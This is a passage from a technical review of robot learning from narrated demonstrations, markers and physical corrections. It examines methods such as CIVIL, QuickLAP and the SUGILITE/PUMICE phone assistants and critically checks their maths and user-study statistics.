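Here $x$ is the state of the robot's own body, $y'$ the masked image, $u$ the action the teacher took, $b$ the marker positions, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the recorded moments. The first loss is small when the policy gives a high probability to the teacher's action, and the second is small when the explicit features predict the markers well. The function $h$ converts the explicit features into marker positions. In the experiments, $h$ left these features unchanged, so they were the network's estimates of the marker positions.

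A policy trained this way works only with masked images, so someone would have to keep naming the objects. The second round removes this requirement. It freezes $f$ and $\pi$ and trains another network, $c$, on the original images $y$:

$$L_{\text{causal}} = \sum \lVert f(x,y') - c(x,y) \rVert^2$$

If $f$ outputs 0.2 for the cup's position in the masked image, $c$ must learn to output 0.2 from the full, cluttered image of the same moment. After training, $c$ replaces $f$, so the robot can run without a microphone, markers or DEVA.

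### The cup and the bowl, with numbers

Suppose the bowl always stands 10 cm to the right of the cup. In one demonstration the cup is 20 cm along the counter and the bowl is at 30, and in another they are at 50 and 60. The robot has to learn where to reach, and this rule fits both demonstrations perfectly for any value of $k$:

$$\text{target} = (1-k) \times \text{cup} + k \times (\text{bowl} - 10)$$

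With $k=0$ the robot goes to the cup, and with $k=1$ it relies entirely on the bowl. If someone moves the bowl to 60 and leaves the cup at 20, the target becomes $20 + 30k$. A robot with $k=0.5$ then reaches for a point 15 cm from the cup. Dai and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear policies.

When the teacher says "cup", the bowl turns black in the training images and only $k=0$ is left. (DEVA's boxes are rectangles, though, so part of a bowl that touches the cup could stay visible.)

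However, the second network trains on the original images, where the bowl is visible again. It has to output the cup's position, and the formula above gives the right answer in every demonstration for any value of $k$. The second loss therefore cannot rule out the confusion that the masks removed.

Dai and colleagues describe optional "play data" that can rule it out. The teacher rearranges the objects and records images, markers and words, but doesn't demonstrate anything. If the cup stays at 20 and the bowl moves to 80, the second network's squared error is $(50k)^2$, which is zero only for $k=0$. Dai and colleagues mainly present play data as a way to cover new positions of the relevant objects, but in this example moving the irrelevant ones matters just as much. Play data takes little effort to collect because nobody has to operate the robot. But the teacher still has to think of moving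 the bowl, and a teacher who thinks of that could also have moved it between ordinary demonstrations.

### How much data a short list of features saves

Dai and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using few features. They conclude that the amount of demonstration data a robot needs grows exponentially with the number of features. Their proof treats the policy as a linear regression in which $d$ features, each with variance $\sigma_\phi^2$, predict an action with noise variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. After $N$ samples, the entropy of the estimated weights, a measure of how uncertain they are, is

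$$h \propto d\,\left(\ln \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_\phi^2} - \ln N\right)$$

They take this to mean that uncertainty rises in proportion to $d$ and falls only with the logarithm of $N$, so each added feature would multiply the data needed.

The formula doesn't support that reading. If the two variances are equal and there are 100 samples, the part in brackets is −4.6. Ten features then give −46 and twenty give −92, so doubling the number of features appears to *reduce* the uncertainty. The entropy increases with $d$ only when there are very few samples relative to the noise. Solving for $N$ at a fixed entropy (with the constant of proportionality set to 1) gives

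$$N = \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_\phi^2}\, e^{-h/d}$$

Since $d$ is in the denominator of the exponent, $N$ levels off as features are added.

This kind of entropy reflects the volume of the region where the weights probably lie, and volumes in different dimensions are not comparable. A square with sides of 0.1 has an area of 0.01 and a cube with the same sides has a volume of 0.001, even though the uncertainty along each side is the same.

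A more useful question is how badly the fitted policy predicts new actions. For ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression, the same assumptions give

$$\text{extra squared error} \approx \sigma_\epsilon^2 \cdot \frac{d}{N}$$

The robot needs about ten samples per feature to keep the extra error at a tenth of the noise variance, or about 200 samples for 20 features and 400 for 40. The number of samples needed grows linearly with the number of features, not exponentially.

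Proportional growth is still a good reason to prefer a short list of features to 120,000 pixel values. The exponential claim could also hold for some nonlinear policies. If the right action can depend on the features in any way, and each of the $d$ features has ten distinguishable levels, there are $10^d$ combinations to learn about. But the proof doesn't cover that case, and a real robot's network lies between a linear policy and an arbitrary one. The case for *CIVIL* therefore rests mostly on its experiments.

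### Simulations with 10 to 120 demonstrations

The simulations used a robot arm at a workbench with coloured blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and a light bulb. Dai and colleagues compared *CIVIL* with behaviour cloning and four other methods, two that used general-purpose image features and two that focused on individual objects. For each method and amount of data, they trained ten policies and tested each in 100 random arrangements.

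In the first task, the robot had to pick up a red block. The block was on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations, but in the tests it was sometimes in the middle too. With 120 demonstrations, *CIVIL* succeeded in more than 80% of tests at the sides and almost always in the middle. The other methods all succeeded more than half the time at the sides but less than 20% of the time in the middle.

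*CIVIL*'s apparently excellent generalization may be partly due to its play data for this task, which matched the demonstrations in amount and had randomly placed objects. If some of those images showed the block in the middle, that position was new to the policy but not to the network that located the block. The alternatives seem to have used only the demonstrations, except for one method that pretrained on the play images. The result shows that extra images without actions can replace some demonstrations, but not how much the markers and masks contribute on their own.

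The second task is a better test of what words contribute. The robot had to open the drawer if the bulb was on and move the sliding door if it was off. The drawer and door were always in the same places, so markers could add little, and the masks had to direct the robot's attention to the bulb. *CIVIL* learned the task from 40 demonstrations and had the highest success rate. Behaviour cloning also did well, which surprised Dai and colleagues. They report that *CIVIL*'s leads over the other four methods were statistically significant, but they give no significance test for its lead over behaviour cloning.

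In the third task, the bulb determined whether the robot should stack the red block on a blue or a pink one, so the robot needed to know both the blocks' positions and the bulb's state. *CIVIL* significantly outperformed all five alternatives. The simulator supplied perfect object boxes and positions throughout, so these results don't reflect any mistakes that the speech recognition model, DEVA or the teacher might have made.

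### Four kitchen tasks on a real robot

Dai and colleagues deliberately built misleading patterns into the training data for a real robot arm, then tested it in situations where those patterns no longer held. An expert gave all the demonstrations.

| Task | Misleading pattern in training | Demonstrations | Test arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | A tomato can stood by for vegetables, a sauce bottle for meat | 20 | 40 |
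| Press a red button | A yellow cup stood behind the button | 10 | 9 |
| Pick up a cup | A bowl stood in front of the cup | 20 | 16 |
| Pull a bowl to the centre | The bowl held an eggplant and stood behind a carrot | 20 | 24 |

*CIVIL* succeeded significantly more often than both alternatives, FiLM and Task-VIOLA, in all four tasks, especially when the target was in a new part of the table. FiLM used the teacher's words to adjust the image features and also needed those words during the tests. Task-VIOLA received separate images of the relevant objects but also features from the whole scene, and it succeeded less than 15% of the time in every task.

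Task-VIOLA had trouble partly because it had to find the objects while the robot was moving, and it often lost them when the gripper touched them. *CIVIL* avoids this because it needs the boxes only during training, which is a practical reason to use the second network. But these tests did not include plain behaviour cloning, so they don't show how much the words and markers improved on demonstrations alone.

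### Ten users with five minutes each

Dai and colleagues then asked ten students to teach the robot to pick up a cup and place it under a coffee machine. The students watched a video of an expert, practised with the joystick for five minutes and heard how to use the markers and give verbal instructions. Each student then taught the robot in two five-minute rounds, one with demonstrations only and one with words and markers as well. Half the students started with each method.

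Attaching markers, which took less than 15 seconds, and recording any play data counted towards the five minutes. People gave about 9 demonstrations with words and markers and about 11 without.

For training, the researchers pooled the data and randomly sampled about seven minutes of it for each method, or 13 demonstrations with words and markers and 15 without. They tested the policies in nine arrangements and repeated the whole process three times. The policy trained with words and markers brought the cup to the machine in more than 77% of runs, compared with about 40% for behaviour cloning.

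These percentages match 21 and 11 successes in 27 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be wide, roughly 59 to 89% and 25 to 59%. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but the doubling of the success rate is a rough estimate.

The robot failed to pick up the cup in 4 of 27 runs (15%) with *CIVIL* and 13 of 27 (48%) with behaviour cloning. Once it had the cup, it reached the coffee machine in 21 of 23 runs with *CIVIL* and 11 of 14 with behaviour cloning. Nine of *CIVIL*'s ten additional successes therefore came from picking up the cup more often. This is puzzling because the cup always started in the same place, and only the coffee machine and the clutter moved.

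The results therefore provide little evidence on whether users' words helped the robot find the coffee machine in a new position, which was the part of the task designed to test generalization. The random clutter may have caused behaviour cloning to fail at grasping the cup, which would fit Dai and colleagues' explanation. The researchers also suggest that training on marker positions makes the robot more precise. If so, much of the benefit would come from measuring where objects are, and less from telling the robot which ones matter.

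The study cannot separate these explanations, because users had either both words and markers or neither. A third round with words alone would have been useful, since most homes have no printed tracking cubes. Interpreting the words was also easier than in the expert tests. The system matched each person's speech to a prepared list of descriptions of every object on the table, so "black Keurig" became "black coffee maker". Serious errors were unlikely with only five objects.

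The study also trained each policy on about 15 demonstrations pooled from ten people, so no robot learned from a single teacher. One person's confusing instructions would barely affect the average, and it is unclear what success rate a typical person could expect after five minutes of teaching. Dai and colleagues say that their approach reduces the total time the robot needs to learn, but the study kept the time equal and measured success. To measure the time saved, they would have to add demonstrations to behaviour cloning until its success rate matched their approach's.

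Participants rated the words and markers as intuitive and easy to combine with demonstrating, with both averages significantly above the neutral 4 on scales from 1 to 7. Dai and colleagues had predicted that people would find teaching this way as intuitive as giving plain demonstrations, and they take the ratings as support. However, every statement on the questionnaire was about markers or speech, so there was no rating of plain demonstrations to compare with. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, which Dai and colleagues say may have helped them understand how the robot learns. People who have never used a robot may not know that saying "the cup" helps and saying "carefully" doesn't.

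### Markers alone, and markers in the wrong place

*RECON* (Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by the same laboratory, used markers without words. The markers were small radio beacons, similar to the tags people attach to their keys, and the researchers trained the robot's features to predict the beacon's position. An expert taught a robot arm to put toast on a blue plate while a red bowl stood somewhere on the table.

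With four demonstrations, behaviour cloning learned to respond to the bowl as well as the plate and put the toast in the wrong place. Adding a beacon near the plate and four seconds of play data, in which the expert moved the bowl around, let the robot deliver the toast accurately. This teaching took about 75 seconds, compared with 66 seconds for the four demonstrations alone. Behaviour cloning needed more than six demonstrations, or at least 100 seconds of teaching, to do as well. The beacon helped less without the play data, as the example of the cup and the bowl suggests.

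Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues also simulated teachers who make mistakes. A robot had to move away from a red object while several objects circled around, and it learned from ten demonstrations. A beacon on the red object gave the best results. A beacon that reported only one of the object's two coordinates was still better than no beacon, and so was a beacon on the neighbouring object. The robot did worse than behaviour cloning only when the beacon was on an object chosen at random for each demonstration, or when a correctly placed beacon gave very noisy readings.

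This is reassuring for laypeople, but the neighbouring object was a useful substitute for the red one because their positions were related. In a kitchen, where people move a bowl and a cup independently, a marker on the bowl would probably not help the robot find the cup.

Mistakes may do more harm in *CIVIL* because it also blacks out whatever the teacher doesn't mark or mention. If a teacher marks the drawer and the sliding door but forgets the light bulb, the bulb is black in every training image. The policy then can't learn when to open the drawer and when to open the door, however many demonstrations the teacher adds. With *RECON*, the robot could still learn to use the bulb from the demonstrations, because the beacons guide its features without hiding anything. Mentioning too much is safer, since an unnecessary object stays visible, as it would in ordinary behaviour cloning.

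Dai and colleagues note that people may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one, and suggest having the robot remind them during teaching. In AutoFocus-IL, by Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, a model trained on images and text identifies and tracks the key objects without the teacher's help. Such a model can probably infer that a cup matters for making coffee, but it has less information when the choice depends on the particular teacher, such as when someone always uses the blue plate because the red bowl belongs to the dog.

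## Using words to interpret a physical correction

In the methods described so far, the teacher performs the task and the agent learns from the recording. A teacher can also let the agent do the task and step in only when something goes wrong. If a semi-autonomous car drives too close to traffic cones, the driver might turn the wheel slightly and say "stay away from the cones". QuickLAP, a method from MIT, uses the sentence to work out what the driver meant by turning the wheel.

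### How a correction differs from a demonstration

A correction is a bit like a very short demonstration. The person takes over for a few seconds, and the computer can record observations and actions as usual. Because corrections start in situations that the agent's own actions led to, they can show how to recover from mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations often leave out.

However, a correction is weaker evidence of how to do the task well. If a driver moves the car half a metre further from a cone, the new position is presumably better than the old one, but a full metre might be better still. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) therefore treats a correction as a comparison between two behaviours. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), other researchers have used corrections as partial demonstrations or as evidence about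 the person's goals.

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than after a single bad action. By the researchers' estimates, their corrections were worse than human demonstrations, and also worse than what the robot did in the same situations once it had finished learning. Part of that gap may come from differences in strategy, since a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot has learned to grasp it from the right. Even so, a robot that copied these corrections exactly could get worse at the task. It could instead infer what the person wanted and plan its own way of achieving it.

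### Why one nudge is ambiguous

A reward function gives each possible route a score, and the robot plans the route with the highest score. In QuickLAP, the score is a weighted sum:

$$R = \theta_1\Phi_1 + \theta_2\Phi_2 + \dots + \theta_d\Phi_d$$

Each feature $\Phi$ measures one aspect of the route, such as distance from cones or position in the lane, and higher values are better. Its weight $\theta$ is how much that feature matters to the driver.

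Suppose a straight route scores 0.5 for cones and 1.0 for lane position, while a route that swerves around the cone scores 0.9 and 0.6. If both weights are 1, the routes tie at 1.5. With a weight of 20 for cones and 1.5 for lane position, the swerve scores 18.9 and the straight route 11.5. The driver has to move the robot from the first set of weights to something like the second.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, developed a rule for learning the weights from a push. The robot bends its planned route in the direction of the push, then compares the features of the two routes:

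$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \alpha\,\Delta\Phi_i$$

$\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change in feature $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns. If a nudge away from the cone raises the cone feature by 0.5, it might also lower the lane feature by 0.4 and bring the car closer to a puddle, which lowers the puddle feature by 0.2. With $\alpha = 1$ and all weights starting at 1, the new weights are 1.5 for cones, 0.6 for lane position and 0.8 for puddles.

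The driver meant only the first change. On the next road, the car will give less weight to staying in its lane and avoiding puddles, even if there are no cones. Repeating the nudge doesn't help, because the same three features change together. After three nudges, the lane weight is −0.2, so the car is rewarded for being out of its lane.

The rule works well when there is only one thing to correct. In their first user study, Losey and colleagues asked ten people to correct a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Each task had only one wrong weight, so the robot had little to misinterpret. People needed significantly less force and time with the robot that learned from their corrections than with one that gave way to each push and then returned to its original plan. They also rated the learning robot much higher for understanding what they wanted (5.10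 against 1.70 on a seven-point scale), though not for predictability.

In a second study, the robot had to learn both the cup's angle and its height above the table. It is hard to push a robot arm down without also tilting the cup, so Losey and colleagues tried a rule that updated only the feature that had changed most. Twelve people used both this rule and the original. The new rule produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and the robot learned better weights when both features needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the new rule protected the cup's angle, but the robot learned the height less accurately.

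Choosing the feature that changed most is still a guess. If the swerve around the cone affects lane position more than cone distance, the robot will update only the lane weight when it should update the cone weight. The driver could prevent this by saying "cones".

### How QuickLAP combines the words with the nudge

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule for pushes with two calls to a language model, which was GPT-4o in the driving experiments. Both prompts contain the driver's words and how much the push changed each feature.

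1. The first call marks each feature as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "stay away from the cones", only the distance to cones should get a 1.
2. The second call proposes a change to each weight and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A vague "stay away!" should lead to a smaller change and less confidence than a sentence that names the cones.

The system then updates each weight like this:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

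Here $\mu_i$ is the change the language model proposes. The language variance $\sigma_i^2$ is smaller when the model is more confident. The prior precision $\Lambda_i$ sets how closely the robot keeps to the current weight.

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If $\delta$ is the change in one weight, the logarithm of its probability after the correction is, up to a constant,

$$\delta\,\Delta\Phi - \frac{\Lambda}{2}\,\delta^2 - \frac{(\mu - \delta)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

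The first term favours changes in the direction of the nudge, the second penalizes large changes of any kind, and the third penalizes changes that differ from the language model's proposal. The slope of this expression is zero at the most probable $\delta$, and solving for that $\delta$ gives the fraction in the update rule.

The table works through four cases.

| Case | Feature change | Proposed shift | Language variance | Prior precision | Update |
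|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear words | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Vague words | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Clear words, nudge in the wrong direction | −0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A feature the words ignore | −0.4 | 0 | 4 | 1,000,000 | −0.0000004 |

In the first two cases, the nudge alone would change the weight by 0.5 and the words alone would change it by 2. The update is a weighted average of the two, with the words counting $1/\sigma^2$ times as much as the nudge. With a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.25, the words count four times as much, so the update is $(0.5 + 4 \times 2)/5 = 1.7$. With a variance of 4, they count a quarter as much, so the update is $(0.5 + 0.25 \times 2)/1.25 = 0.8$. Under the conversion that Abi Nader and colleagues plot in their appendix, these variances correspond to confidences of about two thirds and one third.

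Something similar to the third case happened in the user study, when a participant said "stay away" while steering the robot towards the obstacle. A robot that learned only from the nudge would have become less careful.

In the last case, the first call has marked lane position as irrelevant. This raises the prior precision from about 1 to a million, so the weight barely moves, whereas the rule for pushes would have lowered it by 0.4. (The protection fails if the second call proposes a change to an ignored feature with complete certainty, because the variance is then zero.)

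The robot cannot learn much from the words about a feature that the nudge does not change, because the system keeps learning stable by limiting the proposed shift to five times the feature change. If the cone feature changes by 0.5, a shift of 2 is allowed, but if it changes by 0.1, the shift is capped at 0.5. A driver who says "slow down" while only steering may therefore teach the car almost nothing about speed.

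The formula also wrongly treats the nudge and the proposed shift as separate evidence. The language model receives the feature changes before it proposes a shift, and its prompt describes the current weights as already updated for the nudge. If the proposal reflects the nudge as well as the words, the formula counts the nudge twice.

### Results with simulated drivers

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP with a simulated driver whose true weights they knew. The driver made four corrections per drive, each based on the route that the true weights would produce. Each correction came with one of six phrases, ranging from "be careful" to "steer clear of the cone". They measured error as the squared distance between the learned and true weights, after scaling both sets to the same length so that only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

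| Scene | Nudge only | Nudge, relevant features only | QuickLAP | Reduction from nudge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Cones, puddles and cars, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

The paper's abstract gives a reduction of "over 70%", but only the two simplest driving scenes reached that level. The average error across all four scenes fell by 59%. In a simulated robot-arm task, it fell by 56%, from 0.102 to 0.044. The best driving result is listed with an average error of 0.076 and a standard error of 0.109. The standard error can't be larger than the average when errors can't be negative, so at least one of these figures is wrong or mislabelled.

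In the middle column, the words are used only to select features, which accounts for a little under half of the average improvement. The proposed shifts account for the rest. Clearer wording also helped. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.514 for nudges alone, 0.277 with "be careful" and 0.167 with "steer clear of the cone". Even the vaguest phrase was useful, presumably because the language model's input showed that the nudge had moved the car away from a cone.

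Abi Nader and colleagues also tested a language-only version, which leaves the nudge out of the update formula. It did about as well as the full method, with an error of 0.202 against 0.206 in the four-lane scene and 0.043 against 0.044 in the robot-arm task. This doesn't show that the nudge is unnecessary, because the language-only version's prompt still included the feature changes the nudge produced.

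In a stricter test, described in an appendix, the language model received the words without the feature changes or current weights. The error was much higher because the model could not identify what "Careful!" or "Stay away!" referred to. Interpreting vague words therefore depends heavily on the nudge. The simulations don't show that the Bayesian formula adds anything once the language model has information about the nudge.

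### Twelve experts and fifteen other drivers

In a pilot study, 12 expert users each did three rounds of correcting a simulated robot arm with a 3D mouse while explaining their corrections aloud. The researchers compared nudges alone, the language-only version and full QuickLAP. As in the simulations, both versions that used language learned more accurate weights than nudges alone, and their errors were similar to each other.

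In the pilot, the system took roughly three to six seconds to respond: about a second to record the speech, one or two more to transcribe it, and 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for each call to the language model. A car at 50 km/h travels about 40 to 80 metres in that time, so the words would probably come too late to change how it passes the cone that prompted them, but they could help with the next one. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models and on-device speech recognition could cut the delay to less than a second.

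The main study had 15 participants aged 22 to 35, whom the paper calls non-experts, although many had a technical background. They used a steering wheel and pedals to correct a simulated car. Everyone tried all three methods, each in a different driving scene, with the order and pairing balanced across participants. For each method, they watched the driving they were to teach, gave their corrections, watched what the car had learned and filled in a questionnaire. At the end they ranked the methods.

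| Measure | Nudge only | Language only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability (seven-point scale) | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Collaboration | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Ease of use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictability | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Preference rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| Error in the learned weights | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Participants found QuickLAP significantly more understandable (p = 0.023) and more collaborative (p = 0.029) than nudges alone. The differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant. The collaboration result is less certain than reported, because the overall test of the three methods appears to contain an error. The paper gives F(2, 28) = 2.714 with p = 0.048, but that F value corresponds to p ≈ 0.084, which is above the usual threshold for going on to compare pairs of methods.

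QuickLAP also ranked significantly higher overall than nudges alone (p = 0.022) and language alone (p = 0.048), and it had significantly lower error than either (p = 0.040 and p = 0.015, respectively). Its error was about 21% lower than with nudges alone, a far smaller reduction than in most of the simulations.

The language-only version did much worse with these drivers than in the simulations. Abi Nader and colleagues attribute this to indirect phrases such as "move to the right lane", which do not correspond to any of the robot's features. That is plausible, but the setup suggests another explanation. Participants started every kind of feedback by moving the wheel, and those who expected the car to learn from speech alone had little reason to steer properly. The language model's prompt would then have contained a poor correction. If the study also used the cap on proposed shifts, a tiny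 movement of the wheel would have made even a perfectly worded instruction nearly useless.

A user can correct a robot with words alone if the robot gets its physical information elsewhere. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants watched a simulated robot arm and typed corrections, for example to keep coffee away from electronics. The researchers combined these corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and the system learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

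### What the preference for QuickLAP shows

Participants' preference for QuickLAP is consistent with the measured error, and they ranked the methods after seeing how the car drove following their feedback. But they also knew whether each method had let them speak, steer or do both. Some may have preferred QuickLAP because it let them do both, regardless of what the car learned.

The understandability ratings give some reason to suspect this. Language alone scored 3.40 and nudges alone 2.03, although the car learned almost equally badly from both. Language alone had about three quarters of QuickLAP's advantage over nudges in this rating. People may feel a robot understands them because they have explained themselves in words, even when its weights are no more accurate.

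The ratings were also low in absolute terms. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, even QuickLAP's 3.83 for understandability was below the midpoint. The robot arm in the first study by Losey and colleagues used no words but scored 5.10 on similar questions, probably because it had only one weight to learn.

The remaining error is also large. If the study used the same true weights as the simulations, a car that gave every feature equal weight would have an error of about 0.54, measured as a plain squared distance. That is slightly better than the cars that learned from nudges or language alone, and only a little worse than QuickLAP's 0.46. The paper's formula also divides the squared distance by the number of features. If the reported figures include that step, equal weights would have an error of about 0.1, lower than all three methods. Participants had good reason to prefer QuickLAP to the alternatives,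 but after their corrections the car's priorities were still far from the ones they had tried to teach.

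## Turning narrated demonstrations into programs

The methods described so far turn the teacher's input into numbers inside a policy or a reward function. Another approach turns a narrated demonstration, in which the teacher explains the task aloud while doing it, into a program with explicit steps and conditions, such as "wait for the ball, then pass if the teammate is free". The teacher can point to a wrong step in a diagram of the program. A program can also store which step it has reached, which the policies in *InterPReT* could not do.

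### Early phone assistants

Much of this approach is older than today's language models. PLOW paired narration with clicks in a web browser in 2007. From 2017, Toby Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did something similar for Android phones with three assistants, SUGILITE, APPINITE and PUMICE, each extending the one before. The language software in these assistants is now out of date, but the ambiguities it had to resolve still arise whenever someone teaches by demonstration.

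The first assistant, *SUGILITE* (Li, Azaria and Myers, 2017), used the user's command to work out which parts of a recording could change. Suppose a user says "order a cup of iced cappuccino" and then places the order in the Starbucks app. A plain recording of the taps could only order the same drink again. SUGILITE compares the command with the labels on the buttons the user tapped. "Iced cappuccino" appears in both, so SUGILITE treats the drink as variable and collects the other drinks on the same menu as alternatives. The user can then order a latte by voice without another demonstration.

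A lab study suggested that people with little or no programming knowledge could automate tasks this way. According to *Demonstration + Natural Language*, a review of the project by Li, Mitchell and Myers (2021), teaching a task usually took three to six times as long as doing it by hand. Teaching therefore saves time only for tasks that people repeat several times.

SUGILITE could still misinterpret a tap on a list whose contents change. Suppose a restaurant app lists a sushi bar 200 metres away, a steakhouse 300 metres away and another steakhouse 900 metres away, and the user taps the second entry. The tap fits "the second result", "the closest steakhouse" and the restaurant's name. The next day, each description could match a different restaurant.

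Li, Labutov and colleagues (2018), in *APPINITE*, dealt with this by asking the user for the reason. The assistant holds back the tap so that the list stays on the screen. It turns the screen into a graph of facts, such as which entry contains which distance, and turns the user's sentence into a query on that graph. For "the closest steakhouse", the query is

$$\text{target} = \underset{x \,\in\, \text{steakhouses}}{\arg\min}\ \text{distance}(x)$$

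This picks the entry at 300 metres, the one the user tapped. If the user says only "a steakhouse", the query matches two entries, so the assistant highlights both and asks for another criterion. If the user says "the closest restaurant", the query picks the sushi bar, and the assistant reports that the description doesn't match the tap. However, "the second result" also matches only the tapped entry, so a user who says this carelessly gets no warning, even though the script may choose a sushi bar the next day.

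Li and colleagues asked 45 online workers to narrate tasks on a simulated phone to find out whether people would give useful reasons for their choices. With minimal guidance, 88% of the descriptions gave a reason that would also apply to new data, such as "the highest rated action film". With detailed instructions and examples, all of them did. But the researchers had first discarded 32% of the responses as irrelevant or careless, so the percentages apply only to people who were making an effort.

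Six people, five of them graduate students in technical fields, then used APPINITE itself in 20 situations each. The assistant produced the intended description on the first try in 106 of 120 cases (88%), and rewording fixed the rest. Because the experimenter pointed to the feature on the screen that participants should describe, the study tested whether the software could interpret a stated reason, but not whether people would think of the right reason on their own.

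### Conditions and missing alternatives

The third assistant, from Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019), in *PUMICE*, could also learn rules with conditions. When a user says "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino", the assistant recognizes the "if" without knowing what counts as hot or how to order coffee. It then asks about each gap:

1. The assistant asks how to tell whether it is hot. The user answers that the temperature must be above 85 degrees Fahrenheit.
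2. It asks where to find the temperature. The user opens a weather app and points to the reading.
3. It asks how to order the drink. The user demonstrates this in the Starbucks app.
4. It asks what to do if it is not hot. The user asks for a hot latte, which needs no new demonstration.

The user states the rule in words and demonstrates where to find the number and how to carry out the order. They can later reuse parts of the rule. If they say "if the oven is hot, start the cook timer", the assistant asks whether "hot" has the same meaning as before. The user can keep the comparison but change the threshold to 400 degrees and use the temperature from the oven's app.

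The questions address vague conditions and missing alternatives, two problems that Li and colleagues observed when 58 people described such rules. Among people who saw no app screenshots, 33% used vague conditions such as "if it is daytime", compared with 9% of those who saw a screenshot with the relevant information. Of 39 descriptions, 18% lacked an "otherwise" that the assistant would need, and another 33% lacked one that a human listener could probably infer. The hotel robot that Tyshka and Louie tested solved the problem of missing alternatives by asking what to do if a guest says no.

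Ten people, six of them non-programmers, then taught PUMICE four rules each. All ten completed every task, each taking 19 to 25 minutes in total. Non-programmers took about a minute longer on average than programmers, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, participants could retry until the rule worked, and a tutorial had told them to explain new concepts with information they could find in apps. The study had no comparison group because the researchers knew of no other tool that people with little programming experience could use for these tasks.

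PUMICE could not handle combined conditions such as "cold and raining". Scripts from this family of assistants could not repeat a step for every item on a list, and they could fail after an app changed its layout. Language models can now parse most of the sentences that the older software could not. But even perfect parsing would not reveal what temperature a particular user considers hot, so the assistant would still need to prompt the user or assume a value.

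### Recording a soccer tactic

Phone apps have labelled buttons and readable text, which make it fairly easy to connect words with actions. Physical tasks lack these cues, and they may involve other people who react to what the learner does. Kim, He and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to soccer tactics in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*.

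The teacher stands on a real lawn and wears a mixed-reality headset that adds a virtual ball, a goal, teammates and opponents. They move by walking and use handheld controllers to pass or shoot. While they play and talk, the system records three things:

- video from a virtual camera
- the time of every pass, shot and marked position
- the time of every spoken word.

The system uses the times to insert the actions into the transcript. If the teacher says "move around here" and marks a spot, the system adds the spot's coordinates right after "here", because a program couldn't otherwise tell which place the teacher meant. Video frames, perhaps one per second, accompany the text.

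A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then writes the program. Kim and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, apparently the same GPT-5 mini that wrote the policies in *InterPReT*. The model receives the recordings, a few example programs and a list of available functions. Some functions are actions, such as moving, passing and shooting. Others check conditions, such as who has the ball, how far apart two players are and whether the passing lane between them is clear.

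The program is written in Scenic, a language for describing scenes that vary from run to run. In the published example, the teammate starts 2 to 4 metres from the learner and the opponent 5 to 10 metres away. Each run draws new positions from these ranges, so even two demonstrations can lead to many different practice situations.

### From "lure the opponent" to a program

In the main example, the player tries to draw a defender away from a teammate. In the first demonstration, the teacher explains that the player should move to either side of the field to receive a pass. If the defender follows, the teammate is free, so the player should pass the ball back. In the second demonstration, the defender stays with the teammate and the player shoots.

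The model turns this into a finite state machine, a set of states joined by links. Each state is an action, and a link leads to the next state when its condition is true.

| What the teacher explains | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Move to either side to receive a pass | Moves to a spot with a clear passing line, to the left or right of the opponent |
| Receive the ball | Waits until the player has the ball |
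| Pass back if the opponent comes after you | Goes to "pass" if the teammate is free |
| Shoot if the opponent stays with the teammate | Goes to "shoot" if the way to the goal is clear |

A condition can also interrupt an action before it finishes, for example if the ball arrives while the player is still running.

The language model makes some decisions that the teacher never mentioned. The published program checks for a pass before it checks for a shot, so the player passes if both are possible. A coach might prefer the shot. The program also waits until a pass or a shot is possible, so if the opponent stops halfway and blocks both, the player will stand still indefinitely.

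### Choosing where to run

"Either side" describes a region, so the program needs a way to choose a point. Each spatial condition gives every spot on the field a value between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues combine these values as follows:

$$A \text{ AND } B = A \times B \qquad A \text{ OR } B = A + B \qquad \text{NOT } A = 1 - A$$

For the lure, the formula is "clear passing line AND (left OR right)". The table applies it to four spots with made-up values.

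| Spot | Clear line | Left | Right | Result | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide on the left | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 43% |
| Wide on the right | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 43% |
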